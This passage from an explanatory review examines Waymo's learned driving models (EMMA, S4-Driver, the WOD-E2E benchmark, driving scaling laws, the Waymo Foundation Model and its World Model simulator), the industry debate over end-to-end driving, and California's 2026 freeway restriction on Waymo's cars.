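Gemini's pretraining helped, since the same network did worse than BEV-Planner when it started from random weights. The paper's headline improvement of 17.1% over BEV-Planner, from 0.35 to 0.29, includes the benefit of Waymo's internal data. Without that data, the improvement is about 9%.

Ego-MLP, a small network that receives information about the car's own motion but no camera images, tied with BEV-Planner in this table. EMMA, which uses camera images and a language model, beat Ego-MLP by three centimetres. Li, Yu and colleagues, who built BEV-Planner, had already found in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) that nuScenes scenes are simple enough for models to rely mostly on the car's own speed and motion. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge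 that many of the scenarios "can be trivially solved by extrapolating historical trajectories". A small lead on nuScenes is therefore weak evidence of better planning.

The second test is harder, with forecasts up to five seconds ahead, but the paper describes its data inconsistently. The text describes it as the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, while the caption of the results table describes it as an internal benchmark. The abstract of the journal version (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "in-house". These descriptions may both be right. *S4-Driver* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from Waymo and several universities, combined scenes from the Open Motion Dataset with Waymo's in-house camera images. It reports a five-second error of 0.697 metres for MotionLM, and the EMMA paper reports 0.696, so both papers probably used the same benchmark. Other researchers cannot repeat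 the test without those images.

The S4-Driver figures are averages over the whole period. EMMA's figures are nearly identical, so they appear to be averages too, although Hwang and colleagues label them L2.

| Method | Error, 1 second (metres) | Error, 5 seconds (metres) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MotionLM | 0.045 | 0.696 |
| Wayformer | 0.046 | 0.628 |
| EMMA | 0.032 | 0.681 |
| EMMA with reasoning | 0.030 | 0.664 |
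| EMMA+ | 0.030 | 0.610 |
| EMMA+ with reasoning | 0.027 | 0.543 |

Waymo's team adapted MotionLM and Wayformer to plan the car's path by giving them the route command. Over five seconds, plain EMMA's error was slightly lower than MotionLM's but 8% higher than Wayformer's. EMMA beat Wayformer only after pre-training on 24 million internal scenarios, which cover more than 200,000 hours of driving. Adding reasoning brought its error to 13.5% below Wayformer's. Hwang and colleagues don't report results for a Wayformer with the same pre-training, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the vision-language model from that of the data.

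However, the inputs favoured the older models. MotionLM received a manually prepared map and the benchmark's clean offline tracks of other road users. EMMA had only camera images, the route command and the car's own past motion, so coming close to Wayformer is impressive.

Camera images also matter more here than on nuScenes. When Xie and colleagues removed the images from a similar vision-language model's input, its five-second error rose from 0.798 to 1.081 metres. Removing the car's past motion instead raised the error to 2.009 metres, so past motion was still the more useful input.

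All these results are open-loop. Hwang and colleagues report no test in which EMMA drove, either in simulation or on a road, and ChauffeurNet had shown that a model with lower error can drive worse. The paper also shows sensible planned trajectories in unusual scenes. In one, EMMA plans to slow for a squirrel, which its detection training did not cover. In another, it plans to move into the oncoming lane to get around construction cones. Hwang and colleagues selected these examples and three failures, including one in which EMMA plans to pass too close to a motorbike.

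### What stood between EMMA and a real car

Waymo presented EMMA as research and listed several obstacles to using it as "a standalone model for driving". The model can process at most four frames of video, so it has no record of a cyclist who disappeared behind a van before those frames. It also takes no input from lidar or radar, which measure distance directly. Hwang and colleagues explain that vision-language models rarely accept such input, and that networks for processing it have been trained on far less data than those for images.

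EMMA's explanations are also a weak point because they aren't guaranteed to match the trajectory, though Hwang and colleagues say they often do. If an explanation mentions that a pedestrian may step into the road, an engineer still can't be sure that the trajectory accounts for the pedestrian.

Closed-loop testing would be expensive, because a simulator for EMMA has to generate realistic images for every camera as the car moves.

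EMMA is also slow. Hwang and colleagues built a faster variant that outputs shorter trajectories and no explanations, but it runs only three times per second. A car at 30 miles per hour travels about 4.5 metres between outputs. The researchers did not report this variant's planning error, and it loses whatever accuracy the explanations added.

### Two follow-ups: S4-Driver and WOD-E2E

S4-Driver addresses EMMA's poor handling of three-dimensional space and its short memory. Vision-language models are trained mostly on flat pictures, but planning requires the positions of things around the car. Xie and colleagues divided the surrounding space into small blocks, calculated where each block would appear in each camera image, and copied the image features from those points into the block. Most blocks contain only air or distant buildings, so the network learns to keep the few thousand most useful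 ones.

A single image shows an object's direction but not its distance, so every block along the same line of sight gets the same features. To reduce this ambiguity, Xie and colleagues added earlier frames and made the attention layers account for the distance between blocks.

Together with a few other changes, this cut the five-second error of the base model, Google's PaLI, from 0.798 to 0.693 metres. Pre-training on unlabelled internal recordings lowered it to 0.655. On nuScenes, S4-Driver's error was 0.31 metres with extra training data, about the same as EMMA's. Its tests were still open-loop, and it still did not use lidar.

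Another change was to generate several trajectories and average them. This reduces displacement error but brings back the averaging problem that MultiPath was built to avoid.

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) addressed the weak benchmarks by releasing *WOD-E2E*, a dataset of 4,021 segments of unusual driving, with events such as animals on the road, cyclists losing control and people directing traffic around construction. An automated search of one batch of 6.4 million recorded miles kept 6,888 miles as candidates, and human reviewers then rejected about 70% of those, leaving about 0.03% of the driving.

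Instead of comparing a prediction with the one recorded trajectory, the benchmark compares it with three that human raters have scored from 0 to 10. The raters take off two points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. A prediction close enough to a rated trajectory earns that trajectory's score. Further away, the score falls to

$$s \times 0.1^{\,d-1}$$

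where s is the raters' score and d is the prediction's distance from the rated trajectory, divided by the distance allowed. For a car moving at 11 metres per second or more, the allowance three seconds ahead is one metre sideways and four metres lengthways. A prediction 1.2 metres to the side of a trajectory rated 10 would therefore get 6.3. The benchmark uses the best of the three results and averages over two moments, three and five seconds ahead.

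Across 19 submitted models, displacement error and rater score were only loosely related. WayNet, for example, had one of the lowest errors but a lower rater score than most of the others. This supports the case for a new measure, but the new measure also has flaws. Xu and colleagues set a minimum score of 4, so a model that turns right where every rated trajectory turns left gets 4 rather than 0. The benchmark is meant for dangerous situations, yet it gives the same score to a disastrous trajectory and a merely poor one. It is also still an open-loop test.

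### The dispute over pure end-to-end driving

Waymo kept EMMA as a research model, but some competitors have built their products around a single network. Tesla announced its switch to this approach in 2023, and Alex Kendall, chief executive of the start-up Wayve, called the decision "vindicating for me" (Fortune, 2025).

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, argued in a 2025 talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, that "codifying human values is really difficult". His example was a puddle on an empty two-way road. Most drivers would go around it through the oncoming lane, but an engineer would struggle to write down how bad driving through a puddle is compared with being on the wrong side of the road. In a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, he called such choices "mini-trolley problems". A network can learn to make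 them from human driving.

A learned planner such as ChauffeurNet could in principle learn the same trade-off from recordings, so the puddle example alone doesn't justify a single network. But ChauffeurNet would need a perception system that includes puddles in its output. Elluswamy's stronger point is that the interface between perception and planning loses information, including the uncertainty in the perception system's output. He added that a single network responds in a predictable amount of time.

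Wayve emphasises adaptability. One large network has let it deploy in hundreds of cities without high-definition maps, according to *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital's summary of an interview with Kendall.

The two sides differ most clearly on how to check such a system. Elluswamy said engineers can prompt Tesla's network to report objects, road edges or its reasons, and that this gives "some guarantees" about safety. Hwang and colleagues had considered the same idea for EMMA and concluded that it guarantees nothing, because the reports might not match the trajectory. They agree more on testing. Elluswamy acknowledged that good open-loop results may not carry over to driving, and he showed a neural simulator that generates video for all eight of a Tesla's cameras in response to the car's actions. EMMA lacked this kind of tool,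 though Elluswamy gave no measure of the accuracy of Tesla's simulator.

Waymo objects to leaving everything to one undivided network, not to end-to-end training. Dragomir Anguelov, its head of research and a co-author of *EMMA*, has said that "you can still have modules and train things end-to-end", as quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that a design like EMMA's makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. The article argues that both sides exaggerate their differences, and points out that Wayve's diagram of its system includes a "safety expert sub-system".

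In August 2026, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that the company had tried pure end-to-end driving and found that it fell short of its "safety bar" for a service of its size. He said that even the best models still hallucinate, and that a car cannot try again when they do. In an accompanying post, Waymo argued that engineers cannot easily understand how a single network reaches its decisions, and that vision-language models are too slow and too weak at spatial reasoning to control a car alone. Waymo's cars run a separate onboard check on each proposed trajectory.

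Neither the interview nor the post included test data. Waymo did not say which end-to-end systems it had tried, how often they failed or what level of safety it requires. It also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, read the post as a rebuke to Tesla, and Axios noted that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would favour a company with years of testing. The complaints about speed and spatial awareness match EMMA's published limits, but EMMA was a small, camera-only model from 2024, and its results are weak evidence of how safely a larger single network could drive in 2026.

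## Scaling laws and the Waymo Foundation Model, 2025–2026

Waymo has measured how much driving models improve with size, using models similar to MotionLM rather than EMMA. In June 2025 Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters to test whether driving models follow a scaling law like the one for language models. A language model's error falls along a smooth curve as training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used in training) increases.

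Each model received five seconds of recorded movement and predicted motion tokens for eight road users over the next 11 seconds. The data covered about 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles, all driven by human safety drivers. The team left out autonomous miles to keep example quality high.

### How large a driving model should be

A fixed amount of compute can train a large model on few examples or a small model on many. The team chose seven compute budgets, the largest more than 100 times the smallest, and trained models of different sizes at each one. Very small models can't capture the variety of driving, and very large ones use up the budget before they have learned enough. Plotting error against model size therefore gives a U-shaped curve, and its lowest point is the best size for that budget.

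Across the seven budgets, the best number of parameters N and the best number of training examples D grew with compute C as follows:

$$N_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{0.63} \qquad D_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{0.44}$$

With ten times the compute, the best model has about 4.3 times the parameters (10^0.63) and trains on about 2.8 times the examples (10^0.44). The margins of error run from 3.5 to 5.1 times for parameters and from 2.4 to 3.2 times for examples. Throughout these ranges, using all the extra compute to make the model ten times larger would waste some of it.

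The best driving model was about 50 times smaller than a language model with the same training compute, and it needed far more data for its size. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so a model needs a lot of data to learn rare situations. They also suspect that driving takes less stored knowledge than language does, and more spatial reasoning. They did not test either idea. Small models are useful to Waymo because they run fast enough for a car, but the models in this study were given a list of objects and lanes as input. A model that also had to interpret camera images might need to be much larger.

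In a pure power law, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by the same percentage. Waymo's curve bent away from that pattern, with smaller gains at the larger budgets. Adding a constant gave a much better fit:

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + L_{\infty}$$

L is the error in predicting motion tokens. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks towards zero as compute grows, leaving L∞, the error that extra compute cannot remove. Some of that error may be unavoidable, because no model can always predict whether another road user is about to turn left.

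But Baniodeh and colleagues mainly suspect that their own set-up causes the floor. They cut each 30-second recording into 16-second examples that start 1.5 seconds apart, so neighbouring examples share 14.5 seconds of driving. The 541 million examples therefore contain much less variety than the same number of non-overlapping examples would. The models also received only a basic description of each scene from the perception system. If that description is the main cause, richer sensor data would lower the floor.

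In two smaller experiments, the study tested small models and training on other road users' movements. A small model could compete with a larger one by generating more trajectories and clustering them, but beyond a certain point the larger model used computation more efficiently. Models trained only on the movements of surrounding road users could also predict the movements of Waymo's own car, with ten observed miles as useful as two or three miles of recorded expert driving.

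### Whether larger models also drive better

To test how well the models drove, the team briefly trained each one to plan for Waymo's car along a given route, then let it drive in 30-second simulations. Some of the other road users repeated recorded movements, while others were controlled by learned models that could react to the car. Ten times a second, the planner generated 128 trajectories and followed the one closest on average to the others, with an adjustment for progress. Unlike S4-Driver's averaging, this method always selects a trajectory that the model generated.

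A model can avoid collisions by making less progress, as BC-SAC may have done. The team therefore adjusted the models so that all had a similar balance between getting well ahead of the human driver and falling well behind. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or if its progress differed greatly from the human's in either direction. Failures fell as training compute rose, on a curve much like the one for prediction error.

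This doesn't necessarily contradict ChauffeurNet, where the model with the lower displacement error drove worse, because ChauffeurNet's models had different training objectives. Baniodeh and colleagues kept the design and the objective the same and changed only the scale. When two models differ only in scale, the one that predicts better has probably learned more about how traffic behaves, which also helps it drive. A model with a different design can predict more accurately for reasons that don't help it drive, such as extrapolating the car's past motion. Open-loop scores can therefore help a team decide how far to scale one design, but they are a poor way to choose between designs.

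The closed-loop test is also a weak measure of safety. It counts both collisions and differences in progress as failures, so a larger model could have fewer failures without having fewer collisions. A car that drove safely but much more slowly than the human would fail. The team picked interesting and varied scenarios, so the failure count can't be converted into a rate per mile of ordinary driving.

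Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents the result as the first sign that more data and compute can improve "real-world" performance, although no car drove on a road in the study. Baniodeh and colleagues were more careful, warning that their range of compute was too narrow to establish a power law for driving performance. They also cited a 2024 report by Zheng and colleagues that closed-loop results improve with more training data.

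Later work by other researchers supports the general trend. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) measured collisions and road departures separately, and both fell along a similar bending curve. For models trained by imitation, the gains levelled off after about 20,000 scenes, far fewer than Waymo's 59.8 million recordings.

The amount of data at which improvement slows may depend on the planner's design. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026), a planner that outputs a single trajectory improved more slowly after about 8,000 scenes. A diffusion planner, which turns random noise into a trajectory step by step and can represent several possible futures, kept improving at the same rate up to the largest dataset tested. It may still level off with more data, because Waymo's models can also represent several futures and their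 improvement slowed at a far larger scale.

### The parts of the Waymo Foundation Model

In October 2024, the same month as the EMMA paper, Waymo's *Behind the Innovation* introduced the Waymo Foundation Model as a "next generation" design that would combine Waymo's own driving models with the general knowledge of vision-language models. Anguelov spoke of an "opportunity" to build one, but the post also described such models as already improving Waymo's cars, so readers could not tell how much of the design was in use.

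Waymo described the Waymo Foundation Model more fully on 9 December 2025 in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*. Several deadly incidents involving pets had recently brought the company bad press. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, reported that a spokesperson denied the post was a response to the coverage and said it was meant to show AI specialists how Waymo's technology differs from its competitors'. Understanding AI took the post to mean that the model now controlled Waymo's commercial fleet.

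The model has three parts. The Sensor Fusion Encoder quickly combines camera, lidar and radar data to locate objects. The slower Driving VLM, a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Gemini and fine-tuned on driving data, interprets unusual scenes from camera images. Both feed the World Decoder, which predicts what other road users will do, produces a detailed map and generates trajectories for the car. To illustrate why the fast encoder is necessary, Dolgov told Understanding AI that "milliseconds really matter" when an object appears from behind a parked car.

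The three parts of the Foundation Model exchange embeddings, unlike the parts of a traditional modular system. Embeddings are lists of numbers whose meaning the model learns. During training, errors in the World Decoder's output lead to adjustments in all three parts, so the embeddings come to hold information that helps with driving, which for a pedestrian might include the position of the head and arms. Waymo gave few details of how this works, but Understanding AI suspects that the method resembles MoST.

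The model also outputs explicit objects and lanes, so engineers can test the encoder on its own by checking whether it found everything in a scene. They can't fully explain a trajectory from these outputs, because the World Decoder also uses the embeddings. But a separate system can compare the trajectory with the listed objects before the car follows it.

### A burning vehicle, and the final check

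Waymo illustrates each component's role with the example of a burning vehicle in the road ahead. The Sensor Fusion Encoder can locate the vehicle and detect a clear lane beside it, which gives the Waymo car room to drive past. The Driving VLM can use general knowledge from Gemini to recognise the fire and what it implies, then send a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route.

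A slow model can be useful here because a fire is often visible from a distance. Waymo says its vision-language models contribute "hints", in keeping with its view that they cannot control a car alone. The burning vehicle illustrates what such a model can add, but Waymo does not report how often the model recognises such hazards.

An onboard validation layer checks each trajectory before the car follows it. Waymo describes the layer as a separate AI-based system that compares each trajectory with physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if the trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. The layer might not help with the fire, because a path through the clear lane hits nothing and may break no law. If the VLM missed the fire, the layer would have to detect the danger itself. Waymo says the layer uses reasoning "inspired by Generative AI", but doesn't say what that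 reasoning can detect.

Waymo also doesn't say whether the layer has any perception of its own, so it is unclear how independent the layer is. The World Decoder produces some of the signals used for validation, and the explicit objects come from the Foundation Model too. If the model failed to detect a fallen ladder, both the planned trajectory and the check on it might ignore the ladder.

### Teachers, students and two learning loops

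Waymo first adapts the Foundation Model into large "teacher" models for three jobs:

- the Driver, which generates the car's actions
- the Simulator, which generates virtual scenes and traffic
- the Critic, which looks for poor driving and scores it

The teachers are too big to run in a car or over hundreds of millions of simulated miles, so Waymo trains a smaller "student" on each teacher's outputs. This method is called distillation, and MotionLM's team had planned to use it. A recording shows only what one driver did, while a teacher can also supply probabilities for the alternatives, such as a 70% chance that a cyclist will wait and a 30% chance that they will go, so a student can learn more from each example. Waymo says that students trained this way have "much better scaling laws", but it has published no curves like those in the 2025 study.

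The onboard student has limited time and computing power. According to Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026), the car makes all its real-time driving decisions on its own computers, within milliseconds. Custom chips process data from 13 cameras, as well as lidar and radar, and provide more than 1,000 trillion operations per second. The computer has two halves, and either can take over if the other fails.

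The Driver, Simulator and Critic improve the system through two loops. In the inner loop, Waymo trains the Driver in simulation with reinforcement learning, which it had held off from doing in 2018 because it lacked realistic simulated road users. In the outer loop, the Critic searches recordings of driverless trips for poor driving. Waymo generates better alternatives, trains the Driver on them, tests the new version in simulation and reviews its safety before release. The company now has far more driverless miles than manual ones to learn from.

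Because all three models come from the same Foundation Model, they may share its blind spots. If that model did not treat a flooded road as dangerous, the Driver might enter the water and the Critic might not flag the mistake. Waymo acknowledges that without a good Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". It also uses rider feedback and the judgement of human experts, which should catch some shared mistakes, but it does not report how often the Critic agrees with people.

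### Generating a world to practise in

Testing a camera-based driver in simulation requires new images for every camera as the car moves, one of the obstacles described in the EMMA paper. In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which generates these images (Bloomberg, *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout*, 2026). It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that creates interactive 3D environments and was trained on a large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images.

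Engineers can control the simulated car's movements, rearrange the road and the other road users, or set the weather and time of day with a text description. They can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. Methods that reconstruct a recorded drive work poorly when the simulated car strays far from the original route, because no camera captured the scene from its new position, but the World Model generates the missing parts. A faster version can run longer scenes with much less computation.

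Generated detail can look convincing and still be wrong. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and the company has few real recordings of such things to compare them with. It published videos but no measure of their accuracy, and no evidence that practice in these scenes reduces mistakes on the road. It also did not explain how a simulator based on Genie 3 relates to the Simulator it derives from the Foundation Model.

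### Missing measurements, and the record on the road

Waymo's posts on the Foundation Model give no model sizes, benchmark scores or ablations (experiments that remove one part of a system to measure what it contributes). Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the Driving VLM improves the driving or how often the validation layer rejects a trajectory. A newer diagram in Tsui's slides, *ML at Waymo* (2026), adds text prompts and the car's driving history to the inputs and shows the VLM producing written rationales, but the slides contain no measurements of the model either.

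Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, according to Nusca (2026), in *What California regulators want from Waymo*. These figures cover the whole service and can't be credited to the Foundation Model alone, because the miles go back to well before the December 2025 post and remote staff could help when a car ran into problems.

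On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered an active construction closure and another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were controlling traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. It had also paused them after similar incidents in May, made changes, and begun gradually resuming them in late July. The department said the cars kept entering construction zones despite those changes.

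Crash statistics can miss this kind of failure, since a car can drive into a closed lane without hitting anything. The outer learning loop is supposed to find and correct such mistakes, but the first round of corrections was not enough here. Nusca does not report which part of the system was at fault. California will keep the restriction until Waymo shows that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards.
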